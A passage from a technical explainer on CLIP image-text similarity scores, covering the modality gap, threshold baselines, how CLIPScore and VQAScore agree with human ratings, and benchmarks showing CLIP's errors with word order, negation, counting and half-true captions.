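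Other experiments give conflicting results on which tasks benefit from a smaller gap. Yaras and colleagues trained models from scratch on COCO and found that models with smaller gaps were better at search, but the gap had no clear effect on classification. Fahim and colleagues used extra loss terms to reduce the gap from 0.66 to 0.08. Classification improved slightly, but the share of photos whose correct caption ranked first fell from 28% to 26%.

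Moving the embeddings after a model has been trained helps even less. Liang and colleagues looked for the gap that gave the best accuracy on each of five classification tests. It was larger than the original gap on three tests and smaller on two. Accuracy rose most on satellite photos, from 54.1% to 56.5%. When Schrodi and colleagues zeroed the dimensions that contribute most to the gap, search got worse. They also compared 98 models and found that those with larger gaps did slightly better, if anything, probably because larger models do better for other reasons.

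All these tests rank candidates, so they provide little evidence about thresholds. In the formula of Yaras and colleagues, the gap applies the same shrinkage and shift to all cosines. Closing the gap would raise the score of every correct pair, but a detector with a suitably higher threshold would accept the same pairs as before. A single threshold becomes unreliable when the general level of scores differs from one image or caption to the next.

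### Captions that score high with every image

To find such differences, write each embedding as the centre of its modality plus a remainder. Let the image be m + u, where m is the centre of the images, and the caption n + v, where n is the centre of the captions. Both embeddings have length 1, so their cosine is their dot product:

(m + u) · (n + v) = m·n + u·n + m·v + u·v

The term m·n is the same for every pair, about 0.15 by the estimate above. The term u·n depends only on the image and raises or lowers its score with every caption. Likewise, m·v depends only on the caption and raises or lowers its score with every image. Only u·v depends on the specific combination of image and caption.

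Search removes one of the two offsets, the query's, because it is the same for all candidates. A detector with one threshold removes neither.

The size of these offsets in practice is less clear. Schrodi and colleagues found that the dimensions that separate the modalities vary a lot in one modality and hardly at all in the other. If all captions have a value of about 0.5 in such a dimension, an image with a value of 0.2 there gets about 0.1 added to its cosine with every caption, and an image with 0 gets nothing. The effect disappears if the captions' shared value is close to zero. For the art collection, Wang and colleagues report average scores from 0.33 to 0.38 across categories. These presumably come from the second encoder, because all of them exceed the first one's overall average. The differences between categories could be offsets, but some categories may simply have better descriptions.

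An invented example shows the effect on a detector. The vague caption "a lovely view" scores 0.25 on average with a sample of unrelated photos, and "a torque wrench" scores 0.14. These averages are the captions' *baselines*.

| Photo | Caption | Correct? | Cosine | Caption's baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | "a lovely view" | Yes | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Wrench | "a lovely view" | No | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
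| Wrench | "a torque wrench" | Yes | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Harbour | "a torque wrench" | No | 0.13 | 0.14 | −0.01 |

Searching with either caption finds the right photo. But a detector with a threshold of 0.25 accepts "a lovely view" and rejects "a torque wrench" for the wrench photo. No other threshold gets both right, because the wrong pair has the higher cosine. If we subtract the baselines, any threshold between 0.01 and 0.06 classifies all four pairs correctly.

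A caption's average score over a sample of images is its dot product with the centre of those images, so a developer can compute the centre once and then get any new caption's baseline from a single dot product. Subtracting this baseline removes m·n and m·v from the formula above. The same procedure with a sample of captions gives each image a baseline. Subtracting that would correct the scores in the earlier invented table, where the sketch and the floor plan scored lower than the photographs with both right and wrong captions.

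However, baselines depend on the sample used to compute them, so a centre computed from holiday photos may be wrong for a detector that receives scanned invoices. They also can't help if the scores of right and wrong captions are closer together for some kinds of images than for others. Finally, subtracting baselines changes what the score measures. Even an ideal scorer, whose logit is the log co-occurrence ratio plus a constant, would give a specific caption a lower average score than a text that fits every image equally well, because the specific caption rarely occurs with most images. Subtracting the baselines therefore favours specific captions. This may suit someone who is screening out vague captions, but it moves the score away from the ratio the model is trained to estimate.

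### Are cosines between two images reliable?

A more general objection to cosine similarity is that some training objectives leave cosines arbitrary, as Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) show in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*. They analyse simple linear models of the kind that recommend products to users, trained on dot products without fixing the lengths of the embeddings. If two products have the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), their cosine is 0. Multiplying the first number of every product embedding by 3 and dividing the first number of every user embedding by 3 leaves all dot products between users and products unchanged. Under one of the objectives they study, the loss is unchanged too. But the two products' embeddings become (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8.

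This problem mostly doesn't affect CLIP's image-text scores, because CLIP's loss uses the cosines themselves, and stretching a dimension would change them. The warning is more relevant to cosines between two images, which people use to find similar pictures. Several researchers have argued that these cosines are unreliable because CLIP's loss never compares two images, so two photos can be equally close to the text "cat" and still be either near each other or far apart.

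Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, reply that training ties each image to many texts. If an image embedding has 512 numbers, its cosines with 512 texts that point in independent directions determine it completely, and therefore also determine its cosine with every other image. This argument assumes that the text embeddings are fixed, although training moves them too. Herzog and Wang also give a derivation without that assumption. The gap still affects the level of cosines between images. In the simplified model of Yaras and colleagues, two images share the coordinate γ, which adds γ² to their cosine, whereas it subtracts γ² from the cosine between an image and a text. A threshold chosen for image-text pairs therefore doesn't work for pairs of images.

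The experiments compare CLIP with DINO, a family of models trained on images alone. Herzog and Wang used one photo to search an easy collection of cats and dogs for others of the same animal. CLIP scored 87.1 out of 100, compared with 99.3 when the query was text. DINOv2 scored only 81.8 and the newer DINOv3 84.3, so CLIP's lack of image-image training can't explain its lower score with photo queries. SigLIP 2 does have such training, and its cosines have almost the same distribution as those of SigLIP, which doesn't.

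Their explanation is that two photos can be similar in many ways, so a cat on a sofa may resemble a dog on a sofa more than a cat in a tree. To test this, they kept only the directions in CLIP's embedding space along which texts of the form "a photo of [category]" vary most. Across 13 collections, this raised the average search score of one CLIP version from 41.6 to 49.0. On driving scenes, where the task was to find photos with the same weather, the score fell by 2.3 points, as expected if the discarded directions describe the background.

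Herzog and Wang show that the usual evidence for a flaw in CLIP's image-image cosines has another explanation, but they acknowledge that these results don't rule out such a flaw. Either way, two photos of cats can score lower than a photo of a cat and one of a dog, so a detector can't reliably use a threshold on the plain cosine to tell whether two photos show the same kind of animal.

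## How well does the score agree with human judgement?

Before CLIP, researchers usually graded a machine-written caption by comparing it with *reference captions* that people had written for the same photo. BLEU-4, for example, measures how many short word sequences the texts share, and SPICE compares the objects, attributes and relations that a parser finds in them. Hessel and colleagues dropped the references and scored each caption against the photo itself:

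CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(image, caption), 0)

CLIPScore starts every caption with "A photo depicts", which slightly improved agreement with people. For photos with reference captions, *RefCLIPScore* takes the harmonic mean of the CLIPScore and the highest cosine between the caption and any reference. The harmonic mean of a and b, 2ab/(a + b), stays close to the lower of the two, so a caption that resembles a reference but doesn't fit the photo still gets a low score.

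### Captions for photographs

The first test used Flickr8K-Expert, which has 5,664 image-caption pairs and about 17,000 expert ratings, from 1 (the caption is unrelated to the photo) to 4 (it describes the photo without errors). Hessel and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the rated pairs two at a time. It is the share of comparisons where the metric's order matches the raters' minus the share where the order is opposite, here multiplied by 100. CLIPScore's correlation was 51.2, which without ties would mean the same order in about 76% of comparisons.

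| Collection | Human judgements | CLIPScore | RefCLIPScore | SPICE | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8K-Expert | 17,000 expert ratings | 51.2 | 53.0 | 44.9 | 30.8 |
| Flickr8K-CF | 145,000 yes-or-no votes from crowd workers | 34.4 | 36.4 | 24.4 | 16.9 |
| Composite | 12,000 ratings | 53.8 | 55.4 | 40.3 | 30.6 |

CLIPScore beat SPICE on all three, although SPICE used four or five references per photo. CLIPScore's lead over ViLBERTScore-F, an earlier metric that uses both the photo and the references, was much smaller, at 51.2 to 50.1 on Flickr8K-Expert and 53.8 to 52.4 on Composite. Much of its advantage over SPICE may therefore come from using the photo at all.

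The correlations also depend on how researchers compute them. Kendall's correlation has two common versions, b and c, which treat ties differently. *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning* (Gomes, Zerva and Martins, 2025) reports 34.4 with version b and 17.8 with version c for the same CLIP model on Flickr8K-CF. Hessel and colleagues found that averaging the three ratings of each pair first raises SPICE's correlation on Flickr8K-Expert from 44.9 to 52.9. So comparing metrics within a table makes sense, but a correlation of 50 in one paper may be no better than 40 in another.

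In Pascal-50S, raters read two captions for a photo, without seeing the photo, and chose the one closer to a reference caption. When people had written both captions and one was wrong, CLIPScore agreed with the majority of raters 99.3% of the time. It agreed 96.4% of the time when a person had written one caption and a program the other, and 70.4% when programs had written both. But when people had written both captions and both were correct, it agreed only 56.5% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The test itself may partly explain this weak result, because comparing captions with a reference favours metrics that use references, such as CIDEr, which reached 65.1% on the same pairs.

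CLIP might have seen some of these photos in training, so Hessel and colleagues repeated the comparison with 250 of their own photos, none of which had been online. Two captioning programs described each photo, and three of the researchers picked the more accurate description. CLIPScore agreed with the majority choice 86% of the time, compared with 93% agreement among people. This makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for the earlier results. However, the test is weaker than the 86% suggests, because the researchers preferred the captions from one program, Microsoft's, 81% of the time, and a rule that always picked those captions would have done almost as well.

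On captions for *New York Times* photos, CLIPScore agreed with human choices only 65% of the time, while METEOR, a reference-based metric, agreed 93% of the time. Nearly all news captions contain names, which often can't be confirmed from the photo. For a picture of a room, CLIPScore was higher for the caption "The dining room at Elle Decor", but raters preferred one that mentioned the Junior League of New York. The room was in a home on that organisation's tour, which the picture doesn't show. The raters also had the newspaper's own caption for comparison, which again gave METEOR an advantage.

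### From many pairs to a single pair

A moderate correlation can be enough to compare two captioning systems. Suppose one system's captions score 0.01 higher on average than another's, and individual cosines have a standard deviation of 0.026, as in the art collection in the previous section. If the scores follow a bell curve and vary independently, the first system's caption scores higher on a single photo only 61% of the time. Over 1,000 photos, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.001, so the first system will almost certainly have the higher average.

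However, averaging removes only random errors. Hessel and colleagues also tested captions written in a given mood, such as dramatic or sympathetic. People found these more engaging than plain descriptions 65% of the time, but CLIPScore was higher for the plain description 80% of the time. If the goal is engaging captions, averaging over more photos would only make CLIPScore favour the wrong system more consistently.

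There is less direct evidence on whole systems than one might expect. Across 12 systems from a 2015 captioning competition, average CLIPScore had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the share of captions that people judged at least as good as a human's. Hessel and colleagues warn that 12 systems are too few, since a metric that outputs random numbers can look good if someone tries it ten times and reports the best run. (They put the average best correlation at 0.91, which seems far too high. A chance correlation over 12 points has a standard deviation of about 0.3, so the best of ten should average around 0.46. But even that is not far below 0.59.)

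A system's average score also doesn't show how bad its worst outputs are. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared four captioning models in *Conformal Reliability*, and the smaller BLIP captioner had the lowest average cosine, 0.233. They then estimated a region that should contain 90% of each model's outputs and searched it for the lowest cosine. This captioner had the highest worst-case cosine of the four because its scores varied less. All the worst cases had cosines near 0, lower than expected even for a random caption, so the search may have found points that don't correspond to any real caption. Even so, this change in ranking is a good reason to look at the spread of scores as well as the average.

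Small differences in CLIPScore mean little for a single pair. Miyamoto, Morita and Zhou (2024), in *Visual question answering based evaluation metrics for text-to-image generation*, show six images, each with a correct text and the same text with one colour wrong. The wrong text got the higher CLIPScore all six times. For a room with a white table, the text with "white" scored 0.598 and the one with "brown" scored 0.599. For a boy with a blue baseball bat, the text with "blue" scored 0.759 and the one with "green" scored 0.812. The researchers presumably chose these examples to make a point, so the examples can't be used to estimate how often CLIPScore makes this mistake.

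### Generated images

Researchers also use CLIPScore to grade image generators, with the prompt in place of the caption. Its scores agree much less with human ratings on this task. A likely reason is that most generated images show roughly the right subject, so the ratings depend on details, whereas Flickr8K-Expert includes captions that have nothing to do with the photo.

*TIFA* (2023) breaks the prompt into multiple-choice questions with known answers. A *visual question answering* (VQA) model then answers the questions from the image, and the score is the share of its answers that match the known ones. Suppose the prompt "two dogs beside a red car" leads to four questions, about the animals, their number, the vehicle and its colour. An image with one dog and a red car would score 0.75 if the model described it correctly, because only the answer about the number would fail to match.

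*Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) presents VQAScore, a metric that uses a single question instead. It puts the whole prompt into the template "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no." The score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes" as the first word of its answer. The paper's own model, CLIP-FlanT5, feeds the output of CLIP's image network into a language model that processes image and question together, so what it extracts from the image can depend on the question. BLIP's matching head works in a similar way, but with a much smaller text network.

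VQAScore takes more compute and memory. The language model in CLIP-FlanT5 has 11 billion parameters, roughly a hundred times as many as CLIP's ViT-B/32. At two bytes per parameter, its weights alone take up 22 gigabytes. Like the matching head, it needs a full run of the model for every image-text pair.

The extra computation improves the results considerably:

| Metric | DrawBench (AUROC) | EditBench (AUROC) | COCO-T2I (AUROC) | TIFA160 (pairwise accuracy) |
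|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore, ViT-L/14 | 49.1 | 60.6 | 63.7 | 54.1 |
| BLIP-2 score | 60.5 | 68.0 | 70.7 | 57.5 |
| TIFA, with a 17-billion-parameter VQA model | 73.4 | 67.8 | 72.0 | – |
| GPT-4V as judge | – | – | – | 64.0 |
| VQAScore, CLIP-FlanT5 | 85.3 | 77.0 | 85.0 | 71.2 |

The AUROC columns are the most relevant for a detector because they measure how well each score separates pairs people accepted from pairs they rejected. On DrawBench, CLIPScore did no better than guessing.

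GPT-4V is an older *multimodal language model* (one that also takes images) from OpenAI. Two methods of prompting it for a rating scored 64.0 and 63.9 on TIFA160, better than CLIPScore but worse than VQAScore. Lin and colleagues argue that the probability of an answer is more informative than the answer itself. A model would write "yes" whether it was 55% or 99% sure.

VQAScore can run on any multimodal model that reveals these probabilities, so newer models can improve it. Ramos, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *DEPICT*, tested this with models from the Qwen family. Their table gives Spearman correlations with human ratings, which compare two rankings and equal 1 if the order is identical:

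| Metric | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.168 | 0.300 | 0.057 |
| BLIP-2 score | 0.273 | 0.429 | 0.143 |
| VQAScore, CLIP-FlanT5 | 0.553 | 0.695 | 0.483 |
| VQAScore, Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.628 | 0.658 | 0.607 |
| VQAScore, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.698 | 0.737 | 0.656 |
| DEPICT, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.720 | 0.780 | 0.667 |

The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model beats the much larger CLIP-FlanT5 on two of the three collections, so VQAScore has improved while needing less compute. CLIPScore remains far behind in every column, and on RichHF its ranking is almost unrelated to the human one.

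DEPICT, the metric in the last row, averages VQAScore with a score based on a list of yes-or-no questions. The model answers each question twice, once from the image and once from the prompt alone, and the score rises when the two answers agree. Two "no" answers count as agreement, which matters when the prompt specifies that something should be absent. On GenAI-Bench, DEPICT raises the correlation by 0.022 but uses more than six questions per image instead of one. That gain is statistically clear, but the gain on RichHF could be due to chance.

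### Does the best metric depend on the prompt?

Agreement with human ratings varies widely between kinds of prompts, which an overall correlation doesn't show. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari et al., 2025) compared 12 metrics with human ratings of 2,400 generated images. Besides the metrics above, it included DA Score and DSG, which also use questions about the image, and ImageReward and HPS, which are versions of BLIP and CLIP, respectively, further trained on human preferences.

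| Kind of prompt | CLIPScore | BLIP-2 | TIFA | VQAScore | Best of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.282 | 0.250 | 0.684 | 0.678 | DA Score, 0.772 |
| Shape | 0.291 | 0.287 | 0.336 | 0.405 | ImageReward, 0.520 |
| Texture | 0.535 | 0.546 | 0.423 | 0.701 | ImageReward, 0.734 |
| Position in the picture | 0.369 | 0.369 | 0.311 | 0.533 | VQAScore, 0.533 |
| Position in depth | 0.315 | 0.416 | 0.195 | 0.339 | DSG, 0.427 |
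| Other relations, such as holding | 0.439 | 0.353 | 0.351 | 0.495 | HPS, 0.535 |
| Number of objects | 0.223 | 0.366 | 0.526 | 0.473 | TIFA, 0.526 |
| Complex prompts | 0.276 | 0.235 | 0.519 | 0.638 | VQAScore, 0.638 |

CLIPScore did not rank first or second on any of the eight kinds of prompts, but it beat TIFA on four of them, so scoring an image by asking questions about it is not always better. If the images are evenly divided, each kind of prompt has about 300, and differences of a few hundredths could easily be chance.

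The success of ImageReward and HPS suggests that CLIPScore's training goal is part of its problem. Like CLIPScore, HPS compares embeddings, but its correlation with human judgement on the number of objects was 0.471, more than twice CLIPScore's.

Kasaei and colleagues also found that the question-based metrics often give scores close to 1, which makes it hard to choose among several good images. CLIPScore's values instead cluster in the middle of its range. Anyone who switches to VQAScore therefore still has to choose a threshold using real examples.

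### Other versions of CLIP

Most of the original experiments would have given somewhat better results with a newer *checkpoint* (a particular trained version of the model). Gomes and colleagues tested 19 checkpoints. On Flickr8K-Expert, version c of Kendall's correlation was 51.5 for OpenAI's ViT-B/32, 53.0 for its larger ViT-L/14, and 56.6 for Apple's best model, which was trained on 5 billion pairs. Which model scores highest depends on how the correlation treats ties. With version b, a multilingual LAION model scores 57.4 and Apple's scores 56.3.

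Changing the checkpoint can also reverse a comparison between two images. Cai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcutting Pre-trained Flow Matching Diffusion Models is Almost Free Lunch*, give an example with the prompt "A group of zebras grazing in the grass". OpenAI's checkpoints scored an image with green land but no grass above the one that people preferred, while a checkpoint from the company Jina ranked the preferred image higher. They therefore used Jina's checkpoint for all their evaluations. A single example is weak evidence for that choice, and Gomes and colleagues found that an earlier Jina checkpoint agreed with people about as well as OpenAI's ViT-L/14. The example does show that a CLIPScore is hard to interpret unless the checkpoint is reported.

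### Artworks and other languages

Better checkpoints helped very little on imitation paintings. *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (Asperti, Tonetti et al., 2025) compared CLIP's cosine with people's ratings of how well 953 AI-generated images in historical styles followed their prompts. The correlation was between 0.38 and 0.44 for all nine OpenAI checkpoints, while different people's ratings correlated with each other at about 0.7. One image, generated from a prompt about two knights fighting, contained only one knight. People marked it down, but its cosine was still high.

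Part of the gap comes from visual defects such as extra fingers. Asperti and colleagues tried to predict human defect ratings from CLIP's image embeddings and failed almost completely. When they combined CLIP's cosine score with the human defect ratings, the correlation with the prompt ratings rose to between 0.45 and 0.50. CLIP was much better at matching 1,521 real artworks with summaries of their descriptions. The best checkpoint ranked the right summary first 82.8% of the time. The best result for artistic style alone was 45.7%, and CLIP often confused related styles such as Impressionism and Post-Impressionism.

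The evidence for other languages comes from multilingual versions of CLIP. Gomes and colleagues took English captions with human ratings, machine-translated them into nine languages and filtered out poor translations. The LAION model's correlation with the human ratings was 73.0 in English and 70.5 in Korean, the lowest of the ten languages. The small drop is encouraging, but people had rated the English originals, and machine translations may use simpler language than native writers would.

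Results are more mixed on MaRVL, a collection of captions by native speakers. Each caption comes with some pairs of photos that it describes correctly and some that it doesn't, and the test is whether the correct pairs score higher. On the stricter of two versions of this test, the LAION model was right 87.0% of the time in Turkish, 74.7% in Tamil and 65.3% in Swahili. Translating the captions into English and using an English-only model was less accurate for Turkish (79.1%) but more accurate for Tamil (85.3%) and Swahili (70.1%), so a multilingual model is not always the better choice for languages with little training data.

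### Where CLIPScore still makes sense

CLIPScore's main advantage is speed. In 2021, Hessel and colleagues scored about 4,000 pairs a minute with ViT-B/32 on one consumer graphics card, so a million pairs would take a little over four hours. For someone who wants to remove captions about the wrong subject from a large collection, the 99.3% accuracy on Pascal-50S matters more than the 56.5%, although that test compared two captions and used no threshold.

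CLIPScore is also useful where good references don't exist. Hessel and colleagues compared its scores for image descriptions from Twitter, which help blind users, with 2,800 expert ratings. The images included screenshots and memes. CLIPScore's correlation with the ratings was 48.4, compared with 25 for the length of the description and 15 for the best reference-based metric, which had to use the text of the tweet as its reference.

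When reference captions exist, CLIPScore can complement metrics that use them. Hessel and colleagues searched for the combination of metrics that best predicted human ratings of captions. CLIPScore or RefCLIPScore was the most informative metric on both datasets, but text-only metrics still improved the prediction. For generated images, there is less reason to include CLIPScore once question-based scores are available. When Kasaei and colleagues fitted a formula to predict human ratings from all 12 metrics, CLIPScore's weight was zero for four of the eight kinds of prompts.

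## Which errors in a description does the score miss?

CLIP rarely scores a caption about the wrong subject above a correct one. It makes this mistake more often when the wrong caption has the right subject but one wrong detail. Researchers test for this with *foils*, which are correct captions with one detail changed to make them wrong. They count how often the correct caption outscores the foil for the same image.

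### Swapped words

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tests whether models account for word order. Each of its 400 hand-made examples has two photos and two captions that use the same words, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants", so a model that ignores word order can match captions to photos only by chance.

An example counts towards the *text score* if each photo scores higher with its own caption than with the other caption. Guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The *group score* also requires each caption to score higher with its own photo, so both correct pairs must outscore both wrong ones. Only 4 of the 24 possible orders of the four scores meet this requirement, so guessing succeeds 16.7% of the time.

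Kargi and colleagues ran the test on CLIP's ViT-B/32 and got a text score of 29.8% and a group score of 7.8%. The group score can fall below chance because some images score higher than others with every caption. If two captions with the same words have almost the same embedding, one photo will often outscore the other with both captions, including the caption that describes the other photo.

Thrush and colleagues gave crowd workers a harder version of the task. They saw one photo and one caption at a time and said whether the two matched, as a detector has to do. The workers still did well, while none of the 12 models did much better than chance. Several of those models process image and text together, as BLIP's matching head does, so joint processing alone isn't enough to do well. On the lightbulb example, only the large version of the ViLLA model got the pairing right, by a margin of 0.00013.

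Some examples are hard for reasons other than word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the examples needed complex reasoning and 12.5% contained unusual text, some of it barely grammatical.

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, built a much larger test called ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), with more than 50,000 cases. One task swaps roles, turning "the horse is eating the grass" into "the grass is eating the horse". Another swaps attributes, so that a crouched cat and an open door become an open cat and a crouched door. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time on both tasks.

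| Model | Attributes | Spatial relations | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62% | 56% | 61% |
| BLIP | 88% | 66% | 56% |

BLIP is much better than CLIP at attributes but close to guessing on verbs. For a photo of a horse eating grass, BLIP gave a probability of 81% to the caption that had the grass eating the horse. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report only one BLIP figure per task, so their results don't distinguish its cosine similarity from the score of its matching head.

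CLIP can also get colours wrong in short phrases. *ABE-CLIP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows a photo of a blue scooter in front of a green vintage car. CLIP scored "blue vintage car" higher than "green vintage car" for this photo. Both colours are in the photo, so a score that ignores which object has which colour can't reliably separate the two phrases.

### Replaced details, negation, numbers and positions

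A program that never sees the photo can still choose "the horse is eating the grass" over "the grass is eating the horse", because the second caption makes no sense. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found such biases in every benchmark they examined, and text-only models even beat the best image-text models. This shortcut made the tests easier, so it gives little reason to discount CLIP's low scores. But it casts doubt on later improvements, because a model can raise its score by learning to reject odd sentences.

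Hsieh and colleagues therefore had language models write fluent, sensible foils, then filtered them to reduce the remaining biases. The foils replace a detail (a brown horse becomes a white one), add a detail or swap two details. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) report in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* that CLIP scored the correct caption higher than the foil for 80% of replacements, 73% of additions and 62% of swaps, compared with 50% for guessing.

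The main benchmark for negation is NegBench, from *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025). A language model proposes something that might appear in a photo but doesn't, and an object detector can confirm that it is absent. Templates then produce captions such as "a street with no cars", and a language model rephrases them. The two tasks are to find photos that contain one thing but lack another, and to choose the right description from options that differ only in what they affirm or deny.

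Kargi and colleagues found that CLIP chose the correct description 30.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) describes earlier results on negation as near chance, with a strong *affirmation bias*, meaning that a model treats "no cars" much like "cars". A detector with this bias would tend to accept the description "a street with no cars" for an image of a street full of cars and reject it for an image of an empty street.

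Counting is another weak point. Kargi and colleagues found that CLIP averaged 34.3% accuracy on counting tasks from several benchmarks, such as telling three horses from four, compared with 65.0% for recognising objects. The tasks offer different numbers of options, so neither average has a simple chance level.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, studied position words with heat maps, which show how much each part of an image contributes to the score. They used 50 computer-generated scenes of simple shapes and compared the heat map for a phrase such as "red object" with the outlines of the objects the phrase describes. The average cosine similarity between heat map and outline was 0.67 for colours, 0.60 for shapes, 0.46 for sizes and 0.28 for positions. Adding "left" to "sphere" did not change how well the heat map matched the outline.

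CLIP's accuracy was 41.4% on What'sUp, a benchmark for spatial relations. Kargi and colleagues also tested 18 other versions of CLIP, most trained further to notice details, and all scored between 39.9% and 44.0%. This narrow range is consistent with all of them mostly guessing.

### A wrong detail can raise the score

Kargi and colleagues' test adds one wrong detail to the end of a short, correct description. They call the result a *half-truth*. If a photo shows a dog that isn't on a skateboard, "a dog on a skateboard" should score lower than "a dog".

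The researchers made the half-truths from COCO captions. A language model, Qwen3-8B, split each caption into objects with their attributes ("brown horse") and relations ("person riding horse"). One object became the correct description. Qwen3-8B then altered another part of the caption to add to this description. It changed an object or attribute, reversed a relation (such as "on" to "under") or swapped the roles in a relation. Two other models screened these additions, and the researchers checked the final ones against the images by hand, discarding any that were true or ambiguous. This left 509 comparisons.

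CLIP scored the correct description above the half-truth, which contains a wrong detail, in only 34.0% of cases. Guessing would give 50%. The figure was 40.2% when the wrong detail was an object or its attribute, and 27.8% when it was a relation. The sampling error on the overall figure is about 2 percentage points, so chance can't explain the result.

Half-truths, which are mostly correct descriptions with one invented detail, are a more serious problem for a detector than swapped words. CLIP scores the half-truth higher than the correct description in 66% of the comparisons, and in those cases every threshold that accepts the correct description also accepts the half-truth. Raising the threshold makes the problem worse because it tends to exclude the correct description first. A swap usually changes the score little in either direction, and few people would submit "the grass is eating the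 horse". Both people and captioning programs are much more likely to produce a half-truth.

Kargi and colleagues also tested whether CLIP gives longer texts higher scores by appending a correct detail to each short description. The longer correct text should score highest and the half-truth lowest. CLIP's scores followed this order in 18.9% of comparisons, barely more than the 16.7% expected from a random order. But length alone doesn't determine the order, since the short description outscored both longer texts in another 15.1% of comparisons.

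Awkward wording may explain part of the result for relations. The method joins the short description to a whole relation, which produces texts like "a log and elephants away from a log". Few web captions read like that, so CLIP's accuracy might be higher with more natural sentences.

### Why the score misses these errors

Yuksekgonul and colleagues attribute the problem to the contrastive training objective. When they shuffled the words in COCO and Flickr30K captions, most models still found the right images almost as often. A training batch rarely contains two captions with the same words in a different order, so a model can match nearly all pairs by treating each caption as an unordered list, or *bag of words*, and learning word order would hardly reduce the loss.

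CLIP's score does depend somewhat on word order, though. One ARO task offers a correct caption and four scrambled versions of it, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. In tests by Koishigarina and colleagues, CLIP picked the correct caption 60% of the time on Flickr30K and 48% on COCO.

Zhao and colleagues tested how words combine in the score. For each of 60 COCO photos, they chose a base word such as "horse", a word that fitted it, such as "young", and one that didn't, such as "white". Adding the heat maps of an adjective and a noun almost reproduced the heat map of the whole phrase, with an average cosine of 0.98 for fitting phrases and 0.95 for wrong ones. Multiplying the maps, which keeps only the places that fit both words, gave 0.79 for fitting phrases and 0.58 for wrong ones. The wrong phrases usually scored only slightly below the base word alone. Zhao and colleagues caution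 that heat maps are imperfect and their samples small, but the results suggest that each word contributes to the score almost independently.

If so, half-truths are easy to explain. Suppose "a log" scores 0.24 for a photo of elephants beside a log. Mentioning elephants adds 0.04 because they are in the photo, and "away from" adds nothing, so the half-truth scores 0.28 even though the elephants are next to the log. This would also explain why CLIP does worse with relations. The false relations in the test name only things in the photo, while a wrong object usually isn't there and should lower the score.

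Another proposed cause is *object bias*, a stronger response to objects than to their attributes. Schrodi and colleagues measured how much more similar two images' embeddings are when the images share an object than when they don't, and subtracted the same difference for attributes. Most of the models they tested were biased towards objects. The bias depends on how likely a caption is to mention something that the image shows, and people nearly always name the main object. When Schrodi and colleagues trained small models on captions that always mentioned colour, the models became biased towards colour instead. Word frequency can't explain the object bias, since attributes appear more often than objects in the captions of LAION-2B, a large web collection.

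But object bias doesn't seem to explain the attribute errors. Models with less object bias weren't clearly better at recognising attributes, while models that were better at recognising objects were usually better at recognising attributes too.

Koishigarina and colleagues found that CLIP's embeddings contain much of the information that cosine similarity misses. They used generated scenes of two coloured shapes, such as a red cube and a blue sphere. CLIP scored the correct caption above one with the colours swapped only 58% of the time. They also trained linear classifiers to name the colour of a given shape from a single embedding. On combinations of shape and colour that weren't in the classifiers' training data, the classifiers were 96% accurate with image embeddings and 100% accurate with text embeddings.

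Guessing among the eight colours would be right about 12% of the time, but that is too low a baseline. Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to recognise the colours without linking them to shapes, and the classifiers still reached 66% with images and 85% with texts. CLIP's image embeddings clearly contain more information about which colour belongs to which shape than those encoders' embeddings do, but the evidence for its text embeddings is weaker. Accuracy with images also fell to about 60% in scenes with many shapes.

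The cosine misses this information because the two encoders store it in different directions. The weights of the image and text classifiers had a cosine of only 0.20. Koishigarina and colleagues therefore trained a matrix A to transform the text embeddings, and scored each pair as image · (A × text). This raised accuracy on the swapped colours from 58% to 95% without changing CLIP itself. A matrix trained on COCO raised accuracy on SugarCrepe's swaps from 62% to 74%. A search engine could apply such a matrix to new queries without recomputing its stored image embeddings.

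### Does more training fix the problem?

Yuksekgonul and colleagues made NegCLIP by training CLIP further with harder negatives. Its training batches include very similar images and captions with some words swapped, so the model can no longer match every pair by words alone. Kargi and colleagues' CS-CLIP also trains on parts of captions, each paired with an incorrect version, such as "horse near barn" with "horse inside barn". Both models are versions of ViT-B/32 trained further on COCO, and they still score pairs with ordinary cosine similarity.

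| Test (accuracy from guessing) | CLIP | NegCLIP | CS-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, all tasks (35%) | 48.5% | 82.4% | 86.9% |
| SugarCrepe (50%) | 76.8% | 82.5% | 82.2% |
| Winoground, group score (16.7%) | 7.8% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| NegBench | 30.6% | 28.6% | 32.8% |
| What'sUp | 41.4% | 42.6% | 43.5% |
| Counting tasks | 34.3% | 38.4% | 37.7% |
| Half-truths from COCO (50%) | 34.0% | 53.8% | 76.4% |

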